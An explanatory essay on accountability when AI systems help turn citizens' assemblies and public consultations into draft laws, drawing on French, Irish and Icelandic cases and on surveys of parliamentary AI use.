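# Accountability when AI turns public deliberation into draft binding rules

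## The steps from public deliberation to a binding rule

Governments and assemblies sometimes ask the public what a rule should say before anyone writes it. A parliament may consult on a bill, a ministry may collect comments on a regulation, or a city may bring residents together to work out the terms of an ordinance. Someone then has to turn the answers into legal text, and AI systems now do part of that work by sorting comments, writing clauses and explaining what the clauses mean. Accountability here concerns who has to explain the text, and to whom, if it departs from what people agreed or turns out to be wrong.

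A binding rule is a constitution, statute, regulation or local ordinance that authorities can enforce once a body with the power to adopt it has done so. Until then, the text is a draft rule, even if it looks finished.

### From mandate to court review

The route differs between countries and between kinds of rule, but most versions contain the same seven steps.

| Step | Who acts | What they hand on |
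|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A legislature, government or council | A question, and limits on what the answer may change |
| Public input | The convener (the body that commissions and runs the process) and the participants | The deliberation output: comments, votes, agreed statements or recommendations |
| Synthesis | The convener's staff, officials or a contractor | A short list of points, each small enough to check against a clause |
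| Legal drafting | The drafter, usually a government or parliamentary lawyer | A draft rule |
| Official review | Ministries, legal advisers, budget officials, committees | A revised draft, often with an explanatory note |
| Adoption | The adopting authority: a legislature, minister, agency or electorate | A binding rule with a starting date |
| Court review | Judges, if somebody brings a case | A ruling that upholds, narrows or strikes down the rule |

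The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Rulemaking Process* explains to general readers the steps US federal agencies follow to make regulations. An agency needs authority from a statute, which may leave it wide discretion (set minimum safety standards for cars) or almost none (require airbags, to these standards, by this date). The agency publishes a proposal with its reasons, generally allows 60 days for comments, and keeps the comments and supporting studies in a public file, the docket. When it issues the final rule, it must respond to the significant issues that commenters raised, though it may group similar comments. The number of people for or against the rule is useful information, but the agency cannot decide on that basis alone, because its decision has to be reasonable on its merits.

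In this procedure, the agency normally drafts the legal text before the public comments. Commenters have no guarantee that the rule will adopt their views, but the agency gives them reasons for its decision. They also have some protection against surprise, because courts require the final text to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning a change the public could reasonably have anticipated. If the final text fails this test, the agency must open a second round of comment. US agencies can also reverse the order through negotiated rulemaking, in which a committee of affected interests works out a proposed text before the agency publishes it.

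Where deliberation does come first, a point can be lost at any handover. Suppose that synthesis, drafting and official review each keep nine in ten of the points they receive. About 73 of every 100 original points then reach the adopting authority, although each office did its job fairly well and none saw the whole loss.

### Consultations, assemblies and elected bodies

The amount of work at each step depends on the kind of public process. In an open online consultation, anyone may comment. This reaches many people and costs little, but the participants select themselves and never meet, so they produce only separate texts. The Department of Transportation receives anywhere from zero to hundreds of thousands of comments on a proposal, ranging from one line to thousands of pages. Whoever synthesizes the comments has to construct any agreement among them, so most of the risk of distorting what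 people meant arises at that step.

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, often 100 to 150, whom the organisers choose by lot and balance to resemble the population. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question with facilitators over several weekends, and settle on recommendations by consensus or vote. The members have agreed on these recommendations, but usually in everyday language. Most of the translation into legal language happens at the drafting step, often after the assembly has disbanded and drafters can no longer ask it what a recommendation meant.

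Voters can also elect people to write a text, as countries have done with constituent assemblies. An elected drafting body writes articles in legal form itself, so this type has the fewest steps between agreement and draft. Its members also have a mandate from voters, which people drawn by lot lack. Lawyers may still edit the articles afterwards, and a parliament or referendum may have to approve them. Types can also be combined, as in 2011, when Iceland's constitution-writers took online comments from anyone.

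### What a legislative drafter adds

Deciding the details of a rule is a larger part of a drafter's job than putting ideas into legal words. The U.S. Department of Transportation gives "you must not operate your aircraft within 20 miles of a thunderstorm" as an example of rule text. Suppose a citizens' assembly had agreed only that planes should keep well away from storms. The drafter would have to set a distance, define "thunderstorm" in a way that a pilot can apply from the cockpit, and decide whether "you" means the pilot, the airline or both. The drafter would also have to consider exceptions, such as for an aircraft already short of fuel, and make the rule enforceable by settling who investigates and what the penalty is.

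The new text has to fit existing law. If another regulation sets a different distance or uses the same word in another sense, the drafter must amend it, repeal it or word the new rule to avoid the conflict. The drafting office of the US House of Representatives has software for part of this task, called the Comparative Print Suite. It shows how a bill would change the US Code, the compiled federal statutes, and returns an error when it cannot confidently determine where a change belongs, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

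Someone must also decide when the rule takes effect and when people must comply with it. A US agency rule ordinarily cannot take effect until 30 days after publication, and the agency may set a later compliance date to give people time to prepare.

Few of these choices are purely technical. Twenty miles would cost airlines more than five, and the imaginary assembly chose neither. The form of a rule matters too. A car-safety rule can prescribe half-inch steel plate, or it can require that a crash-test dummy come through without injuries above a set level, and manufacturers will build different cars depending on which it does. So a drafter has to add a lot. This is compatible with fidelity, the degree to which a draft says what the participants agreed, as long as anyone who loses, adds, weakens or strengthens something states a reason.

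### How a language model writes, and why it errs

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI system trained on very large quantities of text. It writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, the software selects one and adds it, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) explain in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* that this produces a plausible continuation of a text, which is not necessarily a correct one. An invented source appears in the same confident prose as a real one. In legal text, a much smaller error can be damaging, such as "may" where the participants wanted "must", and it reads just as smoothly. Fourie and colleagues think drafting is perhaps what LLMs currently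 do best in policymaking. That seems right, and it makes checking harder, because readers can't tell from the quality of the prose where the errors are.

Some legislators have devised their own checks. News From The States reported that Kent Roe, a state representative in South Dakota, runs all his bill drafts through the chatbot Grok and repeats a question ten times. If nine answers are very similar, he concludes that the tool is working. Because the model selects tokens partly at random, repetition exposes unstable answers. But the model could make the same mistake every time, for instance about a local statute missing from its training data, so someone still has to check the statute itself.

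### Where legislatures already use AI

The figure that 88% of parliaments report using AI has circulated since mid-2026. It comes from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the international organisation of national parliaments. The IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), an account of a meeting in Rome of senior officials from 23 parliaments, gives it as preliminary data from the survey for the *World e-Parliament Report 2026*. The final report followed in November and covers 118 chambers in 89 countries, according to Rey (2026) in *Governance, Data, Technology*. The IPU's *World e-Parliament Report 2024* (2024) had about the same reach, covering 115 parliaments or chambers in 86 countries.

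The 88% figure may overstate or understate AI use. The sample covers fewer than half the world's countries, and parliaments that have AI use to report may be more likely to reply. "Using AI" can also mean anything from transcribing speeches to writing law. But the officials in Rome described use as often informal and undeclared, and a questionnaire sent to the institution will miss much of that.

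More detail is available for the European Union in the *45th Bi-annual Report* of COSAC, the conference of its parliaments' EU-affairs committees. COSAC asked members what they use AI for, and 36 parliaments and chambers answered. Twenty-seven of them (75%) had developed or adopted AI tools. Eighteen named "drafting and/or summarising documents" as a purpose, but the questionnaire put both in one option, so it is unclear how many meant legal text. Five named the analysis of legislative proposals, and none used the tools to manage letters from citizens. Asked about risks, 26 of 33 picked accuracy or reliability, the most common choice.

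In surveys by the US National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the share of state legislative staff using AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, according to *A State of the Art Welcome*, an issue of a newsletter on legislative technology. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers increasingly turn to AI for legislative work* (2025) gives the same figure for 2024. In slides on its 2024 survey, NCSL lists office policies that range from a ban on AI tools to an instruction to use judgement and critical thinking. Most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a March 2026 poll also reported using AI in their legislative work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Both chambers of the US Congress allow chatbots for official work, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that members and staff use AI to draft amendments, among many other tasks.

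These uses fall at several points in the chain. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation*, describes examples at three steps:

- For synthesis, British officials have a tool called Consult that sorts consultation replies into themes.
- In drafting, New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office has tested AI for first drafts of the notes that explain a bill clause by clause, and the US Transportation Department plans to have Google's Gemini draft supporting text for rules.
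- At review, the Italian Senate groups similar amendments so that staff can compare them faster. Estonia's prime minister has urged parliament to check bills with AI, after a tool built by a member of the public flagged a drafting flaw that let online casinos escape some €2 million a month in tax.

Few cases run from public deliberation through AI drafting to an adopted rule. Much of the evidence therefore covers single steps, such as how well software groups comments or how often a machine-written clause contains a mistake, and doesn't show how errors build up from one step to the next. Older cases in which people did all the drafting help show this, because the handovers between steps were much the same.

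### What accountability means

The usual definition of accountability in public administration research comes from a 2007 article by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens in the *European Law Journal*. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or the public. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage because it excludes a ministry that is transparent about everything it does but faces no one with the power to question it.

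The forum changes along the chain. A drafter answers to the minister or committee that gave the instructions, a minister to parliament, members of parliament to voters, and an agency to the courts. People who served in a citizens' assembly usually answer to no one in this sense, since they have no seat to lose. An LLM cannot be the actor, because no forum can impose a consequence on it. Fourie and colleagues therefore conclude that a named person must answer for each decision to which a model contributed.

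Accountability differs from blame, which is a judgement that somebody did wrong. A minister may have to explain a junior lawyer's error to parliament, which may accept the explanation and blame no one. Legal liability differs from both, because it is a duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty that a court can enforce. In many countries legislators are immune from liability for their votes, but a member who votes for a botched statute must still face the electorate. A software supplier could owe the government a refund under its contract but owe no explanation to the people who have to obey the rule.

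Parliaments have done little about this so far. In *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (2026), Rey quotes the IPU's final report as conceding that accountability for AI in parliaments "remains largely unaddressed", and objects that the report focuses mostly on staff without asking whether elected members should answer for the use of AI. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution stating that AI should not replace human political responsibility (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). That principle leaves open which human is responsible. Chile's Chamber of Deputies has gone further on disclosure. According to Rey, it requires a colour-coded declaration of AI involvement on every institutional document and prohibits citing fully automated documents as official sources.

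Three questions remain about a rule that began in public deliberation. The first is who answers for an error when a convener, a drafter, a software supplier and a legislature all shaped the text, since theories of shared responsibility divide the burden differently. The second is how officials can record fidelity, so that a participant or a judge can check the draft against the agreed points. The third is how capture happens, that is, how an interested party gains control of the outcome through a process meant to serve the public. The answers depend on one another. Without a record of who changed what and why, a forum has little to ask about, and a clause supplied by a lobbyist looks like any other drafting choice.

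## Deciding what the public's output binds, and who may change it

Before inviting anyone, the convener has to decide whether the public's output will be advice, a text that the adopting authority must answer point by point, or a text that goes unaltered to a vote. A minister who later changes a recommendation breaks a promise only if someone promised to leave it alone, so the same edit by a drafter can be routine under one mandate and a breach under another.

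When the public's output is only advice, the authority may take, alter or ignore it. This suits questions where the authority must also weigh budgets, treaties or the views of people who did not attend, and it keeps the decision with politicians voters can remove. But the authority faces few consequences for ignoring advice, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it listened and disagreed or never meant to listen.

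Under a duty to answer, the authority remains free to decide but has to say which points it accepts and why it rejects the others. Participants and the press can then examine those reasons. The duty's main weakness is that it allows vague answers. A government can accept a recommendation "in principle" and change its substance months later, when the lawyers write the clause.

A promise to put the text unaltered to a vote gives participants the most influence. British Columbia's government promised in advance to hold a referendum on whatever voting system its 2004 Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform proposed. In 2005, 57.7% of voters backed the proposal, short of the 60% the government required. Because the proposal had to go to voters unaltered, nobody could weaken it or correct any flaws beforehand. An assembly with this mandate therefore needs good lawyers and plenty of time, and lobbyists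 have more reason to try to influence its members.

### "Without filter": the French climate convention

From October 2019 to June 2020, France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 people drawn by lot. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), a state advisory body of civil-society organisations, organised it. The convention's mandate, according to CESE (2020), was to find measures that would cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The members produced 149 proposals.

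President Emmanuel Macron had promised that the climate convention's proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. In *Deux Conventions citoyennes* (Thoury and Pech, 2023), Thierry Pech, who co-chaired the convention's governance committee, notes that this promise covered only proposals written in a form that lawmakers or ministers could use directly, a condition almost everyone forgot. Other proposals would need rewriting. Claire Thoury, who chaired the equivalent committee for the next convention, thinks many people heard a promise to adopt every proposal, when Macron had promised only to pass them on.

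Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who sat on Thoury's committee, is harsher, telling Democracy Technologies that the constitution did not allow such a promise, so Macron could not have kept it. She is right if the promise meant that the proposals would be adopted, since the French parliament can amend or reject a bill. But the government could have submitted the members' own texts to parliament and let it decide.

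The forgotten condition explains why the convention had a legal committee, whose experts helped members turn their proposals into draft laws and decrees. Pech calls the intended product a "quasi-decision" because members had no power to decide but had to work through the same difficulties as someone who did. They did not work through all of them, and Pech regrets that they left open how to pay for their proposals.

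On 29 June 2020 Macron received the members and praised their "coherent project", Natura Sciences reported. But he rejected three proposals outright: a tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The government then wrote its own climate bill. When a National Assembly committee heard convention members in 2021, its chair described the bill as originating in their proposals, according to the Assemblée nationale. That description implies a much looser link between the proposals and the bill than "without filter" did.

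The Climate and Resilience Law of August 2021 covers many of the subjects the members addressed, but with weaker rules. Members wanted to end domestic flights where a low-carbon alternative took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours. They wanted to require owners to renovate inefficient homes by 2040. The law instead bars landlords, in stages, from renting out the worst-rated homes. Members also wanted a crime of ecocide, and parliament created an offence of that name but put it in a less serious class.

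Members of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat separately proposed that Article 1 of the constitution state that the Republic "guarantees" the preservation of the environment and "fights" climate change. The Convention recorded 81% of votes cast in favour of the change and 85% in favour of a referendum on it. The National Assembly kept "guarantees", but the Senate preferred softer verbs, partly because of concern about how courts would interpret a guarantee. Both houses must pass identical wording before such a referendum, so the government abandoned the proposal in July 2021.

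In February 2021, while the bill was before parliament, the members met again to grade the government's response. They gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their proposals into account, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France close to the emissions target. They still gave 7.7 to the idea that citizens' conventions improve democratic life.

### Why counts of "adopted" proposals differ

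Macron rejected three of the 149 proposals, in effect accepting the other 146, or 98%. In 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre reported that the government had taken up about 10%. The two figures could both be correct, because the first is based on what the president announced and the second on what officials wrote.

Whether the flight limit counts as adopted depends on the scoring rule. An observer who asks whether the law restricts short domestic flights will mark the proposal as adopted, one who asks whether the law contains the members' rule will mark it as rejected, and a third will call it partial. Proposals also differ greatly in size, so a government can reach a high percentage by adopting the small ones. To avoid this, Réseau Action Climat's *Les annonces d'Emmanuel Macron passées au crible des marqueurs* (2020) tested the president's announcements against 14 proposals that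 the campaign network had picked for their effect on emissions and social justice. This keeps small proposals from inflating the result, but the result then depends on a campaign group's choices.

People also disagree about what counts as carrying out a proposal. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists measures that the government counted as partly or fully implemented but that the network could not find in the 2021 finance bill. For a proposal to encourage compostable packaging made from plant material, the government cited €80 million in its recovery plan to help local authorities equip themselves for their duties on organic waste. That money might help with compostable packaging, but it is a different measure. Such disputes can't be settled unless someone decides, before the counting starts, what qualifies as adoption and by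 what date it must happen.

### The end-of-life convention: a weaker mandate and a closer result

CESE's next convention had a narrower question from the prime minister, who asked whether the framework for end-of-life care suited the situations people face or needed changes. The 184 members met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023, without a legal committee. Thoury told them that writing the law was not their job. In her view, a convention produces the equivalent of the statement of reasons that accompanies a bill. Pech disagrees, because he thinks having to write something close to law stops members from settling only the easy parts. Landemore objected that speakers told members so often that they had no power to decide that it felt to her "like a democratic regression".

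In March 2023, 75.6% of the 164 members of France's citizens' convention who voted wanted to open access to assisted dying and 23.2% did not, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La convention citoyenne rentre dans les détails de l'aide active à mourir*. Members also agreed on 65 proposals about palliative care and support. They adopted the whole report with 92% of the vote, CESE announced, so most opponents of assisted dying probably voted for the report.

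The government tabled a bill on 10 April 2024, and CESE called the members back on 26 and 27 April. CESE's *Projet de loi sur la fin de vie* (2024) described the meeting as two days of "redevabilité", or accountability. Macron, the health minister and the MP who chaired the committee on the bill came to talk with them, according to CESE's *Reportage de la session finale de la Convention citoyenne* (2024). Thoury had said a year earlier that this session would not include a vote. In Bovens's terms, the politicians explained themselves to a forum that could question them but not impose consequences.

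Two members also spoke to MPs that week, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 18* (2024) records. Soline Castel, who opposed assisted dying, pointed out that 16 of the bill's 21 articles dealt with it and only five with care. Olivier Falorni, the MP leading work on the bill, answered that some of the care measures belonged in a ten-year government strategy rather than in a statute. That is a reasonable argument, though a strategy is easier to drop than a law. Castel added that members could not be disappointed by the differences, because the organisers had told them clearly that they were not writing the bill. The climate convention's members had been told "without filter", and they marked the government by that standard. But the government also followed the second convention more closely, so the mandate can't explain the whole contrast between the two groups.

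Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024 and the bill lapsed. MPs revived it in 2025 as two bills, one on palliative care and one on assisted dying. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 60* (2025), Castel calls the new text on assisted dying too permissive, while Jean-Noël Jourdan, another member, says it matches what the convention's majority wanted, with some reservations. Each judged the text partly according to how they had voted originally.

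The Senate rejected the bill three times. On 15 July 2026 the National Assembly used its right to make the final decision and passed the bill by 291 votes to 241, with 29 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026). The table compares the text in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l'aide à mourir* (2026) with the convention's positions. The figures on method come from CESE's *Synthèse de la Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023), and the other positions come from descriptions by Thoury or Jourdan.

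| Matter | Convention | Law of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 39.9% wanted a free choice between assisted suicide and euthanasia; 28.2% wanted euthanasia only as an exception | Patients take the substance themselves unless they are physically unable to |
| Stage of illness | Life at risk in the short or medium term (Thoury) | A life-threatening, incurable illness in an advanced or terminal phase, with no time limit |
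| Examining the request | A group that includes people from outside medicine (Jourdan) | The patient's chosen doctor, a specialist and another care worker confer, then the first doctor decides |
| Place | Public medical facilities only (Jourdan) | A home, or any facility where health professionals work |
| Minors | No conclusion (Thoury) | Adults only |

On method, parliament chose the option that fewer members had supported. On the stage of illness, it replaced a phrase that Castel herself had found hard to apply. That is ordinary drafting work, but the new definition may also make more patients eligible. The row on minors is the most awkward because Landemore and Thoury, who both sat on the governance committee, disagree about whether the members made a recommendation. Landemore counts the exclusion of minors as a recommendation that the government did not follow, whereas Thoury says the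 members could not reach a conclusion.

The Constitutional Council upheld the law on 14 August 2026, with three reservations about how to interpret it (AP-HP, *Décision n° 2026-910 DC du 14 août 2026*, 2026). One lets a private institution refuse to host the procedure if it plainly conflicts with the institution's mission and other institutions can meet local needs (AP-HP, *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026*, 2026). The law appeared in the official journal on 19 August (RTL, *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français*, 2026), but nobody can use it until the government issues decrees.

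Those decrees, which the health minister has promised for January 2027, will settle the form of a request and how doctors verify the conditions. Some opponents hope that the decrees will "correct" parts of the law, and one has said he will challenge them in court, according to Blick's *La loi française sur l'aide à mourir entrera en vigueur en janvier* (2026). On 2 December, Robillard (2026), in *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir*, described a draft covering the whole procedure from request to later review. Drafting has therefore continued for more than three years after the convention's last working session, and a mandate that ended with the bill would not have covered the decrees.

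### Ireland: the assembly's words and the government's

The 2019 parliamentary resolution that created Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality came closer to the duty to answer, because it provided for a government response to each recommendation. The assembly, made up of 99 members of the public and a chair, reported in June 2021 with 45 recommendations, three of them on the constitution. It described what new constitutional articles should do and left the wording to the state.

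A parliamentary committee then proposed wording that stayed close to the assembly's recommendations. The government chose different wording and put two amendments to voters on 8 March 2024. It held no vote on the remaining constitutional recommendation, which was to refer explicitly to gender equality and non-discrimination in the article on equality before the law.

| | Family | Care |
|---|---|---|
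| Constitution of 1937 | "Marriage, on which the Family is founded" | "by her life within the home, woman gives to the State a support" |
| Assembly, 2021 | Protection "not limited to the marital family" | Language that "obliges the State to take reasonable measures to support care" in the home "and wider community" |
| Government, 2024 | "whether founded on marriage or on other durable relationships" | The State "shall strive to support" care "by members of a family to one another" |
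| Voted No | 67.7% | 73.9% |

The family amendment did roughly what the assembly had asked, although it used a new term, "durable relationships", that nobody had defined. The care amendment departed much further from the assembly's proposal. It replaced an obligation to take reasonable measures, which a court could test, with the word "strive", which requires only effort. It also dropped care in the wider community and covered only care within families. The omission matters to disabled people who want support from public services as well as relatives.

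The government's changes to the wording were only one of several reasons people voted No. Some campaigners opposed the care amendment because of those changes, including the legal-rights group Free Legal Advice Centres, which thought the text too weak. Other No voters disliked any change to the references to women and mothers, found "durable relationships" too vague, or wanted to punish the government. Leo Varadkar, then prime minister, said afterwards that the government had struggled to convince people that the referendums were needed at all, let alone of the details of the wording.

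The two results can be roughly compared because the same people voted on both questions on the same day. The amendment that departed further from the assembly's recommendation did about six points worse. Its wording may have lost it some votes, but the subjects also differed, and the more faithful amendment lost by a wide margin too. Voters were never offered the assembly's version, so nobody knows how it would have done. Comparing the texts does show that the government departed from the recommendation, and it owed an explanation for that whether it won or lost.

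### Should an assembly's word be final?

The choice of mandate reflects a dispute about whether people drawn by lot can have authority over everyone else. Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that they should have real power. She says elections favour people with money, confidence and connections, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance of serving. She also thinks that a varied group tends to solve problems better than a group of similar people, even very able ones. Much of this benefit disappears if politicians can pick what they like from the output. Landemore does not think an assembly has to work alone, and told Democracy Technologies that France should eventually pair its conventions with referendums.

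Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens outside an assembly never authorised its members. They did not choose the members, cannot remove them and did not hear the evidence. Deliberation is supposed to change minds, so the better it works, the further members may move from the views of the public they resemble. Asking everyone else to accept the result then means asking them to defer blindly. Lafont would use assemblies to start public debate, challenge majorities and warn legislators of neglected problems, while leaving decisions to the wider public and its elected representatives.

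A defender of assemblies can reply that voters already defer to legislators on thousands of details they never hear about. Lafont answers that voters can punish a legislator at the next election, and that parties tell them roughly what to expect. That answer works better for prominent policies than for the definitions and exceptions buried in a bill, because few voters know whom to punish for those.

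In the French conventions, the gap between members' views and the public's depended on the subject. Pech reports that 72% of the climate convention's members changed their opinions during the convention, which is the kind of drift from the public that worries Lafont. On assisted dying, Landemore puts public support in polls at more than 80%, slightly above the 75.6% in the convention. A convener can measure the gap by polling the public on the same questions.

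Lafont's objection is strongest against an assembly whose text becomes law with no further vote, which neither France nor Ireland tried. It is somewhat weaker where a referendum follows, because people outside the assembly then make the decision, even if few of them have followed the deliberation. Irish voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion reform in 2018 after assemblies had recommended them, and in 2024 they showed that they were also willing to reject proposals. But most statutes and regulations will never go to a referendum. For those, a duty to respond to the assembly's text point by point seems better, because it keeps responsibility with people whom voters can remove and makes it harder to depart from the text without saying so.

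### What the mandate should fix before anyone uses AI

Human drafters usually know some of the history behind a recommendation and can ask about the rest. An LLM works from the text and instructions it receives, and can turn "take reasonable measures" into "strive to support". If the mandate is silent on what may change, the person who writes the model's instructions ends up deciding. A convener can prevent this by settling a few matters in writing at the start:

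- Which document counts as the output. Make.org, a French company, built an AI tool called Panoramic that answers questions about the end-of-life convention from videos of its plenary sessions and its final report. Landemore objected that it mostly repeated the experts, because nobody had filmed the members' small-group discussions. A model drafting from such a record could take a witness's opinion for something the members had agreed.
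- Which changes the drafter may make freely, such as numbering and cross-references, and which need a stated reason. The second group should include any change to a number, a deadline, an exception, the people covered or the strength of a duty. It should also include moving a point out of the bill into a strategy or decree.
- Which changes are off limits, such as reversing an agreed point or filling a gap that participants deliberately left open. If members reached no conclusion on minors, the draft should mark the question as open, so that a politician visibly answers it.
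- Who approves each change that needs a reason. This has to be a named person with authority over the text, and the same person should not both operate the model and approve its substantive changes.
- Who may reject the draft, on what grounds, and what happens then. A legislature can normally reject a bill for any reason. If participants may also reject it as unfaithful, the mandate has to say whether their refusal stops the draft, sends it back for another attempt or only obliges the authority to reply in public. It also has to set the majority they need, since Castel and Jourdan read the same bill and came to opposite views.

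## Recording public input so that its effect can be traced: Iceland's constitution

Between 2010 and 2013 Iceland tried to replace its constitution with one that the public had helped to write. The attempt failed, but the drafters saved most of what people sent them, along with successive versions of the text, so researchers could later compare the two. A source record is a dated file of the public's input, the drafts and the decisions in between. Iceland's record holds the input and the drafts but very little about the decisions, so it is hard to find out why the drafts said what they did.

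### From the forum to the council's draft

Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, and the protests that followed brought down the government. Many people also blamed the political system, whose constitution dated from 1944 and was largely a copy of Denmark's. In June 2010 parliament gave an elected assembly the job of revising the constitution, and barred ministers and members of parliament from standing for election to it.

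Before drafting began, 950 people drawn at random from the national register met for a one-day national forum on 6 November 2010 and called for a new constitution. They wanted national ownership of natural resources. They also wanted equal voting rights, because some rural votes counted for almost twice as much as votes in the Reykjavík area. The committee of seven experts that had organised the forum also gave the future drafters a 700-page report, which included two complete draft constitutions.

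On 27 November voters chose 25 people from 522 candidates, with a turnout of 37%. The Supreme Court annulled the election in January 2011 over technical flaws, such as the design of the voting booths, although nobody suspected fraud. Parliament then appointed the same 25 to a Constitutional Council with the same task. One declined, and the candidate in 26th place took the seat.

*Digital Tools and the Derailment of Iceland's New Constitution* (Gylfason and Meuwese, 2016) is partly an insider's account of how the council worked, since Thorvaldur Gylfason, an economist, was a member. The council met from 6 April to late July 2011. It streamed its plenary meetings, but the three committees that wrote the first drafts mostly met in private so that members could speak frankly. The council put provisional drafts on the website, where anyone could post a proposal or comment on one. Members voted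 on each article and then, on 27 July, approved the whole text by 25 votes to none. They gave parliament a polished version two days later.

Accounts differ on how much the public contributed and how often new drafts appeared. The Constitutional Council counted 3,600 comments and about 370 suggestions. In *Does Public Participation Really Matter?* (2017), the political scientist Alexander Hudson started with 323 formal proposals and kept 311, after removing those that came from foreigners or only complimented the council. He found 1,575 comments beneath them, while a later download of the same pages produced 1,479. Gylfason and Meuwese write in one place that a new draft appeared every Friday, and in another that batches usually came two or three weeks apart. Some of these figures measure different things, but a register of every contribution and draft would have let readers check them.

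The committees had to consider formal proposals, but the council had no procedure for the roughly 6,000 comments on social media, according to nordics.info's *Iceland's Constitutional Revision and the "New Constitution"*. People who posted ideas on Facebook therefore had a weaker claim to the council's attention, and probably didn't know it.

### Matching proposals to changes in the text

Hudson wanted to know how many of the 311 proposals had changed the constitution. His method had five steps:

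1. He saved each proposal in Icelandic and in machine translation, and noted its date, author, length and comments.
2. He read the translations and coded each proposal by subject, using a standard list of constitutional topics. He split proposals that covered several subjects, which gave 404 entries.
3. He ran successive drafts through software that highlights every change in wording.
4. He looked for changes that met a specific demand or complaint in an earlier proposal.
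5. He showed his list of matches to several council members, and asked some of the proposers about their own cases.

He found 29 matches, or 9.3% of the proposals. The council adopted the substance of these proposals but never a proposer's exact wording. The number of separate changes is slightly smaller than 29, because two proposals asked to lower the number of signatures needed for a popular initiative from 15% to 10% of voters, and two asked for a ban on conscription.

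Hudson considers this rate remarkably high for a constitution. The council did not necessarily ignore the other 90%, since some proposals contradicted each other and others asked for things the council already intended to do.

| Subject | Entries | Matched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | 133 | 19 | 14% |
| Direct democracy | 23 | 4 | 17% |
| Cultural issues | 57 | 3 | 5% |
| Elections, legislature, executive and courts | 168 | 3 | 2% |
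| Oversight bodies and amendment procedure | 23 | 0 | 0% |

Two-thirds of the matches concern rights. Proposals on direct democracy succeeded slightly more often than those on rights, but four cases are too few to rank the two subjects. The difference between rights and institutions is much clearer, with proposals on rights about 16 percentage points more likely to succeed in one of Hudson's statistical models. Early proposals did better than late ones, and proposals from organisations did no better than those from individuals.

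Hudson's main explanation is that rights can be added without taking anything away. A drafter can add another group to an equality clause and leave the rest of the constitution alone. Changing the number of electoral districts shifts power between town and country, conflicts with what other people have proposed, and requires edits to several other articles. Non-specialists also find it easier to write about rights than about how votes are converted into seats. This probably applies to ordinary legislation too, so a convener should expect public input to affect a bill's entitlements more than its rules for how institutions work.

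The proposals came from a narrow group of 204 people. About three-quarters were men, and the nine most active, all men, wrote 24% of the proposals. A good record of input can show how faithfully drafters followed the people who contributed, but it doesn't make those people representative of the public.

### When a match is a coincidence

Hudson's rule requires the proposal to come before the change. This excludes proposals for something already in the draft, but a proposal and a later change may still have a common source. On 21 June 2011 a member of the public wrote about the importance of free access to information and cited a United Nations report, published a month earlier, that described internet access as a human right. Three days later the council added a right of access to the internet. The proposal may well have prompted this, but council members could also have read the report themselves.

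On the same day, another person welcomed the new right and asked that access be uncensored. The draft of 12 July then promised "unrestricted" access. This match is more convincing than the first because the request concerned a detail of a clause the council had only just written.

A match between a proposal and the draft is weaker evidence of influence when it concerns a popular principle. The national forum had already asked for public ownership of natural resources. Of the 25 election winners, 23 had answered a newspaper's questions on the constitution before the vote, and 22 of those supported public ownership, according to *Constitution on Ice* (Gylfason 2014). Both the forum and the survey came before the consultation, so the principle did not come from the proposals, and proposals that merely repeated it can't have had much effect. Hudson instead credits a proposal of 20 May with a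 detail, the description of the resources as the nation's "everlasting" property.

Hudson argues that coincidence is less likely in Iceland than elsewhere, because parties and interest groups mostly stayed away and left the council with few other sources of pressure. That supports his case, but the members could still have drawn on the experts' drafts, foreign constitutions and their own opinions. His interviews add limited support. No council member called any of the matches spurious, but the members were recalling events from four to six years earlier and had an interest in appearing to have listened. One proposer would not take full credit for a change.

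Matching can also miss influence. If a comment persuades the council to keep a clause, the software has no change to find. Gylfason and Meuwese say that a lack of objections was also useful, because members took it as a sign that a draft was acceptable.

A note from the committee that made each change would settle many of these doubts. The council published minutes, in Icelandic, but Gylfason and Meuwese write that "there are no records" of how it processed and responded to the input. They call its handling of outside input "rather haphazard" and explain that members cared more about debating the substance than about documenting everything. That was understandable, since the council had under four months to write a constitution. But a committee could have written "adopted because of proposal 140" beside a change in a minute or two. Without such notes, Hudson had to reconstruct the connection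 years later and still could not be certain.

### Did the public improve the draft?

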